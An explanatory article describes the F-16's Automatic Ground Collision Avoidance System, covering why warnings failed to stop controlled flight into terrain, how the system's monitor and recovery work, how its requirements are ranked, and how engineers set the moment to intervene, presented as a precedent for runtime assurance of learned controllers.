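# The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System as a Precedent for Runtime Assurance

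## The crashes the system was built to stop, and how it works in outline

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software on fighter aircraft that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies it clear, and hands control back. The US Air Force, NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed it from the mid-1980s. In September 2014 the Air Force began installing it on the F-16, a single-engine fighter that makes up a large part of the Air Force's fleet.

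Engineers flew the early versions on the AFTI/F-16 (Advanced Fighter Technology Integration) research aircraft. Skoog's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (ACAT/FRRP) was the later effort to move the technology from research into production.

Auto GCAS has since become a stock example in a branch of control engineering called runtime assurance, where a trusted monitor checks a controller that engineers don't fully trust and overrides it when safety requires. On the F-16 that controller is the pilot, but engineers would like to use the same arrangement on neural networks, which is why the system interests people who work on AI.

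### Flying a working aircraft into the ground

Controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) is a crash in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground or water. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb et al., 2011) gives the developers' definition, which also includes hitting trees and man-made obstacles. It covers pilots in full control, pilots whose control suffers because they are disoriented, and pilots who have already flown too low, too slow or too far up a canyon to escape.

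Controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) accounts for about 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths but only 26 percent of aircraft losses, according to Air Force figures cited in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. This makes sense because pilots often have time to eject after an engine failure, but have no reason to eject if they don't know they are about to hit the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine counted 87 aircraft and 69 lives lost to CFIT from the F-16's arrival in 1979 until just before Auto GCAS was introduced.

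The percentages are less certain than their frequent repetition suggests. The Air Force Research Laboratory's fact sheet *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology (ACAT)* gives the same 75 percent for CFIT, disorientation and loss of consciousness combined. *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, also from the laboratory, attributes "roughly half" of F-16 losses to ground collisions. Some of the discrepancy is probably due to definitions, since CFIT in the strict sense excludes crashes in which the pilot has lost consciousness. The safest reading of the 75 percent is the broad one, that three quarters of the pilots who died were in aircraft that could still fly, whatever the pilot's own condition.

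One cause of these crashes is fainting. A hard turn presses the pilot into the seat with several times the force of gravity (each multiple is one g), and blood drains from the head towards the legs. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit for many people without protection at about 4 to 5 g, and an F-16 pilot may turn at nearly 9. Anti-g suits and straining techniques raise the limit. Beyond it, vision greys, then goes black, and then the pilot passes out, which aviators call G-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC). The pilot's performance starts to decline about 7 seconds before the faint and stays impaired for an average of 56 seconds afterwards. In a survey of 403 British military pilots cited in the paper, 21.6 percent recalled at least one episode of altered consciousness under g.

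A pilot with spatial disorientation is awake but has a wrong idea of which way the aircraft is pointing or moving. For example, the pilot may mistake a sloping bank of cloud for the horizon and level the wings against it. Dixon, Clark and Endsley (2026), in *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, cite an estimate that in 85 percent of disorientation accidents the pilot never noticed the error, or noticed too late. Over two decades of US Air Force records, more than 60 percent of serious disorientation mishaps were fatal. The thirteen pilots they interviewed thought that an episode typically goes unnoticed for 1 to 15 seconds, but all thirteen had survived, so that estimate may be too low for pilots in general. Air forces have taught pilots about disorientation for decades, and the accident rate has not trended downwards. Disorientation killed two F-16 pilots in the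 last two months of 2014, Air Force Magazine reported, one during an intercept exercise over the Gulf of Mexico and the other on approach to a base in the Middle East.

The remaining causes are failures of attention. Pilots fixate on a target and follow it down, or they have so much to do that they neglect flying the aircraft (task saturation). In 1998 the AFTI/F-16 team re-enacted several fatal accidents in the air, and an Aviation Week writer who rode along described them in *Ground Collision Avoidance System*. In one, a pilot releases a bomb in a dive, pulls up, rolls steeply to the left and looks back to watch it hit. As he watches, the nose falls below the horizon and the aircraft enters another dive, though he thinks he is climbing.

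In these accidents, the engine runs and the controls respond, and for most of the descent a prompt pull-up would save the aircraft, but nobody commands one in time. Pete Mapes, an Air Force physician and pilot who reviewed the mishap records from 2003, similarly concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from neither combat nor mechanical failure. He told Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* that the people in the cockpit had either reacted too slowly to miss the ground or could not react at all.

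### Why warnings did not solve it

Earlier systems in fighters warned the pilot with lights, symbols on the head-up display (the glass panel through which the pilot looks forward) and recorded voices calling "pull up". Amy Burns, who managed the collision avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six different manual warning systems over the years and that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Burns had a replacement to promote, but the Defense Department's examination of its own mishap records also indicated that training and manual warnings had not been enough, according to *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft* (Turner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2012).

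Warnings cannot prevent crashes caused by G-LOC, because an unconscious pilot cannot respond. A conscious pilot can, but may not have enough time. According to Lippert's *Life or death 250 milliseconds*, the pilot needs about a quarter of a second to perceive the cue and decide on a response, and another half second to move the stick far enough for the aircraft to start moving. In a 30-degree dive at 480 knots, which is ordinary for a bombing run, the aircraft drops more than 300 feet in that three quarters of a second, before the recovery is underway. A pilot whose attention is fixed on something else will take longer.

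Sounding the warning earlier allows for the delay, but fighter pilots routinely dive at the ground and skim ridges, so an early warning often goes off when nothing is wrong. Burns said that pilots responded by ignoring such systems or switching them off. A later warning avoids these false alarms but leaves too little time to act. No threshold solves both problems as long as a pilot has to react to the alarm before the aircraft pulls up.

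Warnings have worked elsewhere. Breen (1999), in *Controlled Flight Into Terrain and the enhanced Ground Proximity Warning system*, reports that such crashes fell dramatically among jet airliners after they got ground proximity warnings, and a NASA release that GPS Daily carried describes the problem as virtually eliminated for large commercial carriers. An airliner has no reason to fly near a mountainside, so its alarm can sound early and still nearly always signal real danger.

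A good terrain warning system probably does save some fighters. The Navy and Marine Corps F/A-18 had no CFIT losses for four years after it received one, but the effect then faded. Lippert gives a ten-year average of 0.42 aircraft lost per 100,000 flight hours with the system, against 0.54 over the aircraft's whole life. The lifetime figure includes those ten years, so the true before-and-after difference is somewhat larger. Still, the warnings did not save enough aircraft, and Whitcomb and colleagues concluded that any further large reduction would need a system that flies the aircraft out of danger itself.

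### One intervention from start to finish

In May 2016 a student pilot was flying an F-16 over Arizona with his instructor nearby in another jet. The Air Force later released the cockpit video, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) recounts the event in detail. The student pulled into a turn of nearly 9 g at over 400 knots and passed out. With nobody flying it, the aircraft rolled out of the turn into a dive and fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds.

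The warnings worked as intended. A recorded voice called "altitude, altitude" just above 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000. The instructor radioed the student three times to recover, sounding more alarmed each time. None of this could help, because a pilot needs most of a minute to come round from G-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC) and the student had only seconds before impact.

At about the time of the third radio call, Auto GCAS took over. It rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up at 5 g, and the aircraft bottomed out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the pull-up and added some g himself. The system gave control back once the aircraft was on a safe path. The instructor learned only from the cockpit recording whether the student or the software had saved the jet.

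Two chevrons on the head-up display warn a conscious pilot that a recovery is coming. They appear at the sides and move towards each other, and the system acts when their points meet. In the version that flew in 1998, a voice said "You got it!" when the recovery ended. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) notes that the pilot can cancel a recovery at any time. A disoriented pilot can also start one with a separate control, the Pilot Activated Recovery System (PARS). The system waits until after an alert pilot would normally have pulled up, so it should not interfere with ordinary flying.

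### Why software could do it

The F-16 is a fly-by-wire aircraft, which means that moving the stick sends an electrical signal to a flight control computer, and the computer moves the control surfaces. A program in that computer can therefore issue its own commands without any new motors or linkages. Most of the data the program needs is also available on board. Satellite and inertial navigation give the aircraft's position, and before take-off the pilot loads digital terrain data, a stored grid of ground heights. Skoog's briefing lists "no additional sensors required" among the system's features, and Burns called it "purely a software update".

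That description fits the later F-16s, the Block 40 and 50 models. Earlier F-16s were also fly-by-wire, but their flight control computers were analogue, and in Burns's words "there was no software to modify". Engineers first had to design new digital processor cards for them.

### The parts of a runtime assurance system

Hobbs and colleagues describe runtime assurance as a filter between whoever is flying and the aircraft. The filter takes in the aircraft's current state, *x*, and the primary controller's desired command, *u*(desired), and outputs the command the aircraft receives, *u*(actual). It is designed to keep the aircraft within its safety limits and, as far as those limits allow, to keep *u*(actual) close to *u*(desired). Most of the time, it passes the desired command through unchanged.

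The parts match up with Auto GCAS as follows.

| Part | Its job in general | On the F-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | Carries out the mission; too complex for anyone to verify fully | The pilot |
| Monitor | Watches the state of the system and looks for danger ahead | Software that predicts the path of a recovery and compares it with the stored terrain |
| Switching rule | Determines when control changes hands | Take over when the predicted path touches the terrain; hand back once the aircraft is clear |
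| Recovery manoeuvre | Provides a simple, trusted way out | Roll to wings level, then a 5 g pull-up |

The monitor predicts a recovery even when nobody has asked for one, because distance to the ground alone doesn't show whether the aircraft can still avoid a crash. In defining safety, Hobbs and colleagues separate the states that break no rule at this moment from the smaller set of states in which the system can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. Their example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but certainly will. A fighter 500 feet up and descending at 900 feet per second is in the same position.

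The system must act at the edge of that smaller set, which is hard to write down as a formula for a manoeuvring aircraft. So the designer chooses one escape in advance, such as braking hard or rolling wings-level and pulling up, and the computer repeatedly checks whether that escape would still work. The computer starts the escape just before it would be too late.

None of this involves machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) states explicitly. The paper describes the pilot as the "black box", which an engineer can know only by its inputs and outputs, and Auto GCAS as the "white box", whose workings are fully known. The monitor needs only the state of the aircraft and the shape of the ground, not a model of the pilot's thinking. In principle, an engineer could therefore replace the pilot with a neural network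 and keep the same monitor, without having to verify the network to the same standard. This appeals to people building learned controllers, although Hobbs and colleagues add that they would still need some confidence in the primary controller.

Auto GCAS also fits the formal definition less closely than it appears to in the table. As Hobbs and colleagues define it, a fully assured filter keeps the system safe for all time whatever the primary controller does, and follows that controller's commands only as far as safety allows. Auto GCAS does not guarantee this. The pilot can cancel it, and its designers ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot.

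## Ranking the requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

The Auto GCAS engineers worked from three general requirements, which Skoog's 2009 briefing for NASA lists "in order of priority". The first, "do no harm", allows the system to manoeuvre the aircraft only if there is "reasonable certainty that it will not make the situation worse". The second is that it must not impede the pilot's mission, which in practice means avoiding unneeded recoveries, and the third is that it must prevent collisions.

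The Air Force's version, printed in Airman Magazine, defines harm and interference. The system must not cause a loss of control, manoeuvre beyond the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or endanger either. It must also leave the pilot free to fly at low level, attack ground targets, dogfight and hold close formation. It should act only when the aircraft would otherwise crash.

When two requirements conflict, the higher-ranked one overrides the lower, according to Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*. The system therefore goes inactive if trying to prevent a collision might harm the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.

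### Why preventing collisions comes last

Preventing collisions is the system's only purpose, but it ranks last because it depends on the other two requirements, as Suplisson (2015) explains in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*. The system can't prevent crashes unless its manoeuvres reliably improve the situation and pilots leave it switched on. Pilots had already ignored or disabled warnings that went off too often, and an unwanted 5 g pull-up is harder to ignore than a voice warning. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to open-source software from the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) VAIL project, adds that repeated unneeded recoveries could themselves distract or disorient a pilot.

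Exposure time is another reason to put "do no harm" first. A fighter spends nearly all its flying time in no danger of hitting the ground, so a fault has far more chances to cause a crash than the system has to prevent one. Suppose a fleet loses one aircraft to CFIT every 200,000 flight hours. A fault that flew healthy aircraft into the ground at the same rate would cancel the benefit, even if the system prevented every CFIT loss.

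That argument treats all crashes as equally bad, and civil certification is stricter. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a roadmap that the FAA sponsored but has not adopted as policy, describes a failed rescue as potentially acceptable because the aircraft was already in serious danger. It would require hazards that the system creates to be at least ten times rarer than failed rescues. The number of deaths doesn't justify that difference, since the pilot dies in both cases. Public trust is a better justification. The roadmap warns that flawed safety systems may erode confidence in the industry and its regulators, and a system can't protect people who refuse to fly with it.

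### Where the requirements conflict

Bad attitude data can bring "do no harm" into conflict with preventing collisions. If the sensors show the aircraft upright when it is upside down, a pull-up takes it towards the ground. The FAA VAIL project uses this kind of failure to explain the ranking. If the software can't verify the aircraft's attitude, it inhibits itself, even though there may be a mountain ahead.

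During low flying, the requirement not to interfere can conflict with the requirement to prevent collisions. When a fighter approaches a ridge, an early automatic pull-up leaves more room for error, but the pilot may intend to clear the ridge by a small margin. Non-interference ranks higher, so the system must not pull up early. Engineers had to find out in flight how late it should act.

A version that NASA designed for light aircraft protects well but interferes often. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) ran it through more than 60,000 simulated conditions and found that it protected the aircraft in 98.5 percent of them. When they fed it position data from more than 8,000 real flights, they found that it would have taken over unnecessarily in over 30 percent of them, especially near airports.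 The system does very well at preventing collisions but fails the requirement not to interfere, and they concluded that it needed more tuning. LeClair and colleagues reported few unneeded activations when they flew related NASA software, but they had only 61 hours of test flying, compared with more than 3,000 hours of recorded flights in the 2025 study.

"Do no harm" and "do not interfere" conflict over how hard the automatic recovery should pull. A harder pull lets the aircraft get closer to the ground before the system has to act, so the system interferes less often. The F-16 can pull harder than the 5 g the system uses. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the first pilot the system saved pulled back on the stick himself, reached 7 g and bottomed out about 1,300 feet higher than the automatic recovery would have. But the pilot may be unconscious or looking over a shoulder when the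 system acts, and to do no harm, it must not exceed the pilot's limits. It therefore has to pull more gently and start slightly earlier.

The requirement to do no harm does not cover bruises, however. In *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Skoog warned that the roll in the 1998 version would bang pilots' heads against the canopy, and saw no reason to make the roll gentler.

### Checking the data before acting

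An F-16's flight control computer has redundant channels, so one failure doesn't make the aircraft uncontrollable. The software that flies the recovery runs on that computer because it can command a violent manoeuvre and cancel the pilot's inputs. Griffin and colleagues explain that other parts of Auto GCAS may run on ordinary avionics without redundancy. Without further protection, a single fault in those parts could trigger a roll and pull-up at low altitude.

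The engineers put a set of System Wide Integrity Monitors inside the flight control computer to check the health of the other components and determine whether a recovery is safe. Auto GCAS therefore applies runtime assurance at two levels, supervising the pilot while its more trusted computer checks requests from the less trusted one.

Skoog's diagram of the system places an integrity check at two points, once when the software determines that the aircraft must evade and again when the flight controls carry out the evasion. Together with the other published descriptions, it gives roughly this sequence:

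1. **The aircraft's own state.** The software needs to know the aircraft's position, speed, altitude and attitude. For the civil version, LeClair and colleagues specify a return to standby if position, altitude or airspeed data become too inaccurate for the system to do its job. They consider this monitoring the most critical part of the system after the trajectory model.
2. **The terrain.** The 1998 version used a radar altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below, to compare the rise and fall of the land with the stored terrain data. A good match is evidence for both the map and the aircraft's position, since an error in either would spoil it.
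3. **The prediction.** The software attaches an uncertainty to the predicted recovery path and another to the terrain profile. The 2009 test programme set out to measure how much error came from navigation, from terrain data and from the autopilot, so that engineers could allow for each.
4. **The configuration.** Certain settings, such as lowered landing gear, put the system in standby whatever the terrain ahead.
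5. **The request.** If the predicted path touches the terrain, the avionics request a recovery. The flight control computer flies it only if the integrity monitors still show a healthy system.

The system can sometimes keep working after it loses an input. When the 1998 aircraft flew inverted, it lost its radar altitude, so the software used altitude from the inertial navigation system instead. But if there is no adequate substitute, the system stays inactive and the pilot has no automatic protection.

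Because doing no harm ranks first, the system goes into standby when a reading is doubtful. A pilot who faints during that time will probably hit the ground, even if the reading was correct. If data failures struck at random, the loss would be small, since a system that is unavailable 1 percent of the time would miss about 1 percent of its saves. But they may not strike at random. For example, ice can block an airspeed probe in cloud, where pilots also lose sight of the horizon.

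LeClair and colleagues recommend that extreme speed, bank or pitch should not prevent an activation, even if it makes the recovery less likely to succeed. An aircraft that is certain to crash has little to lose from an attempt. The first requirement, do no harm, blocks action when the system may be wrong about the danger or about which way is up, but not merely because a recovery is unlikely to succeed.

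The Boeing 737 MAX shows the consequences of the opposite error. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down to keep the aircraft from pitching up too far, and it relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings triggered it on two flights, in 2018 and 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, and regulators grounded the type worldwide. LeClair and colleagues conclude from the case that developers must not only show that Auto GCAS prevents collisions but also examine and minimise the risk that its logic causes them in otherwise safe flights. Boeing's redesigned software compares two sensors and stays inactive if they disagree, the same choice the Auto GCAS engineers made.

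### When the system stands aside

Some limits on the F-16 system apply even when all the data are good. The list below combines the 1998 version with later descriptions by Suplisson and by Griffin and colleagues.

| State | What the system does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Landing gear down | Goes to standby | The pilot means to reach the ground |
| Air refuelling door open | Goes to standby | Probably that a sudden roll and pull-up could hit the tanker |
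| Alternate flaps selected | Goes to standby | Probably that lowered flaps change how the aircraft responds to a pull-up |
| Flying too slowly for 5 g | Pulls as hard as it can, with protection down to 2 g | The wings can't produce enough lift for a full recovery |

For the refuelling door and the flaps, *Ground Collision Avoidance System* gives only "safety" as the reason, so the table's explanations for those two are inferences. The 2 g limit follows from physics. In level flight the wings already use 1 g to hold the aircraft up, so a 5 g pull leaves about 4 g to bend the flight path upwards, while a 2 g pull leaves about 1 g.

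The landing gear exclusion matters most, because aircraft do crash on approach. Griffin and colleagues report that the system would have prevented all the F-16's past CFIT accidents, counting only those with the gear up. Several air forces that fly the F-16 asked for protection during landing too. In most past gear-down accidents, the pilot failed to hold the correct descent path, so the engineers studied a system that would detect poor alignment with the runway and fly the aircraft around for another attempt. They found that it would be difficult to integrate and could often interrupt normal landings. They instead proposed helping the pilot land, with options ranging from guidance symbols on the head-up display to a fully automatic landing.

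Landings are harder to recognise in light aircraft. Many, including the Cessna 172 that Hook and colleagues used in their simulations, have fixed landing gear, so the software can't infer the pilot's intentions from the gear's position. The NASA version instead had to recognise a landing from the aircraft's position near a runway. This method sometimes failed to suppress the system during landings, which helps explain why so many unneeded activations occurred near airports.

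### What the pilot controls

The pilot of the 1998 aircraft could choose between an "active" and a "low-level" mode and set a floor, the minimum height the system was meant to keep the aircraft above. The test pilot set the floor at 50 feet for a low-level run and 6,000 feet for a simulated faint.

Pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, so the AFTI/F-16 team at first let them override an automatic recovery with the stick at any time. In tests, a 0.3-second override caused the aircraft to lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The team therefore locked out the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during a recovery. The pilot could still pull harder, and could end the recovery by pressing a paddle switch on the stick or pushing the stick forward with 19 pounds of force.

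During a recovery, the pilot can take back control completely or let the system finish. The only helpful way to share control is to add to the system's pull-up. These limits on the pilot are consistent with ranking non-interference above collision prevention, because the mission is already on hold when a recovery starts and a half-finished roll near the ground is itself dangerous.

The complete cut-off also serves "do no harm", because an alert pilot is the last check on an activation caused by a fault. LeClair and colleagues require such a cut-off on civil aircraft for this reason. But a disoriented pilot may feel that a correct recovery is going the wrong way and cancel it. LeClair and colleagues want clear alerts during a recovery partly to prevent that mistake.

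Suplisson traces the Pilot Activated Recovery System (PARS), the separate control for disoriented pilots, to the AFTI/F-16 programme, where engineers worried that test pilots flying at night with a helmet-mounted display might not know which way was up. The pilots squeezed the gun trigger to start it and, according to a 1992 test report, used it several times to recover from real unusual attitudes. On operational F-16s the control is a switch on the left side of the panel below the windscreen.

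PARS rolls the aircraft to wings level and leaves it in a slight climb. If the nose is low, it flies the same recovery as Auto GCAS. Because the pilot has asked for the manoeuvre, PARS doesn't risk interfering and doesn't need to wait until the last moment. However, it doesn't use terrain data. It can restore a safe attitude and still leave the aircraft heading for a mountain, so it can't replace the automatic system.

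### When acting on doubt is the better choice

Other safety systems do the reverse and intervene when the danger is uncertain. A train's air brakes, for instance, come on when the brake pipe loses pressure, even if the track is clear.

A little arithmetic shows when each choice makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that a crash is imminent, given the available data. Let *L* be the loss if the system fails to act when it should, and *H* the expected loss from acting when it shouldn't. If an intervention reliably prevents the crash, the system should act when

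*pL* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently when *p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*).

A needless stop does very little harm on a railway. If it does a thousandth as much harm as a crash, the brakes should come on when the chance of a crash reaches about one in a thousand. On a fighter with unreliable attitude data, a needless recovery could destroy the aircraft, so *H* approaches *L* and the threshold approaches one half. A fighter is so rarely within seconds of a crash that *p* will seldom reach that level without good data.

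Intervening when the system is unsure there is a danger suits hazards where it can reach a safe state without knowing much about the situation. A train can stop and a reactor can shut down, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying, and the safety of a recovery depends on the data used to plan it. This approach also works better when operators can't easily switch the system off, because frequent false alarms will eventually lead them to do so.

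The same reasoning allows a lower threshold for a warning than for a recovery, because a false warning does less damage. Even so, LeClair and colleagues advise against adding a sound to the alert that comes just before an automatic recovery, because the sound could be a nuisance.

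## Choosing the moment to intervene

Auto GCAS has to wait until an alert pilot would have acted, so that it doesn't interfere, but it must act while its recovery maneuver can still prevent a crash. Its engineers had to find out whether there was any time between those two points, and they needed a measure of lateness that was consistent across gentle descents and steep dives.

### Available reaction time

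The measure used is available reaction time, the number of seconds the aircraft could stay on its present path before starting the recovery and still miss the ground. At zero, the planned recovery must start immediately, and the aircraft only just misses the ground.

For a straight dive the calculation is short. Let *h* be the aircraft's height, *h*(recovery) the height it will lose while recovering, *V* its speed and γ the angle of the dive. Then

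available reaction time = (*h* − *h*(recovery)) / (*V* sin γ).

The numerator is the height the aircraft can spare, and the denominator is the rate at which it is losing height.

*Time Safety Margin* (Gray, 2016), an Air Force handbook on planning dives in flight tests, traces the margin to the F-16 ground collision team of the mid-1990s, who used it to judge the risk of each test dive. The later ACAT/FRRP team kept it. In *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, Skoog (2009) preferred a margin measured in time rather than distance because time puts dives of different angles and speeds on one scale and accounts for the aircraft's performance. Suplisson calls the same quantity "Time Available".

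Popular accounts often confuse available reaction time with time to impact, which is *h* / (*V* sin γ), the time until the aircraft hits the ground if nobody intervenes. Time to impact includes the time the recovery takes. Air Force Magazine describes Auto GCAS as based on time to impact and reports that pilots don't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds "from impact". It then gives the system's threshold in seconds of available reaction time, as if the two were the same.

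In 2009, David Cooley died in an F-22 that was too low to recover from a supersonic dive. Gray recounts that the F-22 team first proposed time to impact as a measure of risk for future dives, but a safety review board told them to subtract the final seconds, when recovery is no longer possible. Pulling out of a vertical dive at 1.6 times the speed of sound takes about 13,000 feet, even at 9 g, and the aircraft covers about 1,600 feet every second. A pilot eight seconds from the ground therefore has no time left to react. Gray writes that this surprised some of the most experienced flight testers in the world.

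### Two dives at the same speed

Suppose a fighter is diving at 250 metres per second, or about 490 knots. It needs one second to roll upright and build up g, and during that second it continues in a straight line. It then pulls 5 g, of which about 4 g bends its path. If its speed stays constant, it flies an arc of a circle with radius

*R* = *V*² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,590 m.

Levelling out along that arc costs *R*(1 − cos γ) of height, so the whole recovery uses

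*h*(recovery) = (*V* sin γ × 1 second) + *R*(1 − cos γ).

| | 30-degree dive | 60-degree dive |
|---|---|---|
| Height lost per second | 125 m | 217 m |
| Height lost while rolling and building up g | 125 m | 217 m |
| Height lost in the pull-up | 213 m | 796 m |
| Height at the last safe moment | about 340 m | about 1,010 m |
| Height with 0.5 seconds of available reaction time | about 400 m | about 1,120 m |
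| Height with 1.5 seconds of available reaction time | about 530 m | about 1,340 m |
| Time to impact at the last safe moment | 2.7 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

The example assumes a fixed 4 g, which overstates the height needed by about 4 m in the shallower dive and 46 m in the steeper one. Gravity opposes the pull-up less when the nose points steeply down.

The pilots can't have meant "1.5 seconds from impact" literally. In the table's 30-degree dive, an aircraft 1.5 seconds from impact is less than 190 m above the ground but needs 340 m to recover.

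It also shows the trouble with triggering at a fixed height. To leave half a second in the 60-degree dive, the system would have to act at about 1,120 m. In the 30-degree dive, the aircraft passes that height with 6.3 seconds of available reaction time left, and pilots would probably switch off a system that took over so early. The same height would be far too low for a vertical dive, which needs about 1,840 m. A fixed distance along the flight path doesn't work either, because at half a second of available reaction time the ground is about 800 m ahead in the 30-degree dive and 1,290 m ahead in the 60-degree dive.

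Pilots have used height rules for decades, and Gray checked a common one, which limits the dive angle in degrees to the height in feet divided by 100. The rule allows a 40-degree dive at 4,000 feet. A 5 g recovery from that dive leaves 16.9 seconds to spare at Mach 0.3 and 2.7 seconds at Mach 0.9. At Mach 1.5 the margin is minus 1.9 seconds, so a pilot who follows the rule hits the ground. Gray suspects that the rule came from an older generation of fighters, and it works quite well at their usual speeds.

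Available reaction time can run down faster than one second per second. Gray warns about manoeuvres such as the split-S, in which a pilot rolls upside down and pulls through the bottom of a half loop, so that the dive keeps getting steeper. Suppose the aircraft in the example is inverted in its 30-degree dive with 1.5 seconds of reaction time left, and the pilot pulls about 3.6 g. One second later the dive is at 40 degrees, and the aircraft is at about 380 m but needs about 530 m to recover. The pilot has used up the 1.5 seconds in less than one second, and a computer that checked only occasionally could miss the last safe moment to intervene.

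### How late pilots were willing to leave it

In *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) considered nuisance warnings the main limitation of the ground collision avoidance systems of the time. They noted that only one criterion existed for separating valid warnings from nuisances, and set out to show engineers how to apply it. The criterion probably came from flight tests at Edwards Air Force Base in California the year before.

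Suplisson describes those tests, which ran from January to October 1997. The team reasoned that an intervention stops being a nuisance at the point where an aware pilot feels that an aggressive recovery has to start. The engineers could not calculate that point because it depends on what pilots feel, so they had to ask pilots to dive toward the ground.

They used PARS, the recovery that a pilot can trigger. From a dive it flies the same manoeuvre as Auto GCAS, so differences in flying skill didn't affect the results. The pilot began a dive and triggered PARS at a height that felt comfortable. If the recovery went well, the pilot repeated the dive and triggered PARS lower, continuing for as long as they were willing to go lower still. The pilot gave an anxiety rating after every recovery. According to Amy Burns of the Air Force Research Laboratory, the pilots covered all dive and bank angles.

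In the ratings, recoveries stopped feeling like nuisances and began to feel justified once the available reaction time fell below 1.5 seconds. The engineers made this the design limit, so the F-16 system may not act any earlier.

The same number of seconds apparently suited widely different dives, which is evidence for measuring in time. In the worked example, 1.5 seconds corresponds to about 530 m in one dive and 1,340 m in the other. If pilots had judged the danger by height alone, the number of seconds would have varied from dive to dive.

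The evidence behind the figure is thin given how influential it is. Suplisson describes the participants only as "several test pilots". Skoog's totals for the AFTI/F-16's collision avoidance work are much larger, at more than 40 evaluation pilots and over 2,500 automatic recoveries, but they cover 22 years and every kind of test. The 1997 pilots were also unusual in that they knew they were about to dive at the ground, had worked down to each height in steps, and trusted the recovery system because it had just worked.

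Other pilots seem to want more time. Gray mentions a trial in which qualified fighter pilots flew standard weapons delivery patterns in a T-38, a jet trainer. All were uncomfortable with a four-second margin, and none went below three seconds without pulling out earlier than planned. The figures are not directly comparable, because the T-38 is a different aircraft and the pilots flew the recoveries themselves. Still, the trial suggests that 1.5 seconds is later than most pilots would leave it in ordinary flying, so a limit set there errs on the side of avoiding nuisance activations.

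The 1.5 seconds in the 1997 tests reflects how late pilots were willing to recover. Billie Flynn, a Lockheed Martin test pilot who worked on the system, gave Aviation Today a different account, describing it as the last point at which an aware pilot could prevent a crash. But at that point even a 5 g recovery could wait another 1.5 seconds, and a pilot can pull harder than 5 g. If the pilot in the example reached 9 g within the same one second, recovering from the 30-degree dive would take only about 230 m. The pilot could then start about 0.8 seconds after it was too late for the automatic recovery to prevent a crash.

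### What makes the gap possible

Burns told Air Force Magazine that the team designed the system to activate when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of available reaction time remain. The pilots' limit is 1.5 seconds, so an alert pilot has 0.7 to 1.25 seconds to recover before the computer does. A pilot who hasn't reacted by then is probably unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere.

The remaining fraction of a second has to cover every error in the system's data and predictions. In the 30-degree dive, the aircraft loses 31 m of height in 0.25 seconds and 100 m in 0.8 seconds. The threshold is probably a range because the system adds a safety buffer to the terrain, and the aircraft descends through the same buffer faster in a steeper dive. For example, it would descend through a 50 m buffer in 0.4 seconds at 30 degrees and 0.23 seconds at 60.

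Pilots start a recovery earlier than the computer does, partly because they keep a margin that it doesn't need. A pilot can't calculate how much height a recovery will take, may misjudge the dive, and knows that a late or weak pull would be fatal. The computer calculates the recovery continuously and starts it without a reaction delay, so it can safely wait longer.

The force of the recovery matters just as much, because a recovery much gentler than 5 g would have left no good moment to intervene. If Auto GCAS pulled only 3 g, leaving 2 g to bend the path, it would need about 550 m to recover from the 30-degree dive. Pilots are content to wait until about 530 m, so the system would either annoy them by acting first or act too late to save them. At 4 g, the gap between the point where pilots would pull up and the last point where the system could recover would be about 0.9 seconds in the 30-degree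 dive. In the 60-degree dive it would be less than 0.3 seconds, barely enough for the smallest margin the F-16 system uses.

### When the gap closes

Some pilots deliberately fly with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. According to Gray, this happens in the worst cases of low-angle strafing (firing a gun at targets on the ground) and in some airshow manoeuvres. By this measure, the system can't distinguish a pilot who plans to pull out with half a second to spare from one who has fainted. High-angle strafing also worried the developers, according to FlightGlobal, because pilots don't want the computer to take over during an attack.

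In these cases the designer must choose between interfering with a skilled pilot and protecting one who has made a mistake. The F-16's design mostly avoids this choice because such flying is rare, and Gray notes that it takes extensive training and practice.

The gap also narrows in low, nearly level flight, because the aircraft loses little height each second. In a 5-degree dive at 250 metres per second, it loses 22 m each second, or 33 m over the full 1.5 seconds. If the stored terrain height or the altitude estimate is wrong by that much, the system may act before the pilot would or after it is too late. Adding a bigger buffer to cover the error makes the system act sooner, which uses up the gap.

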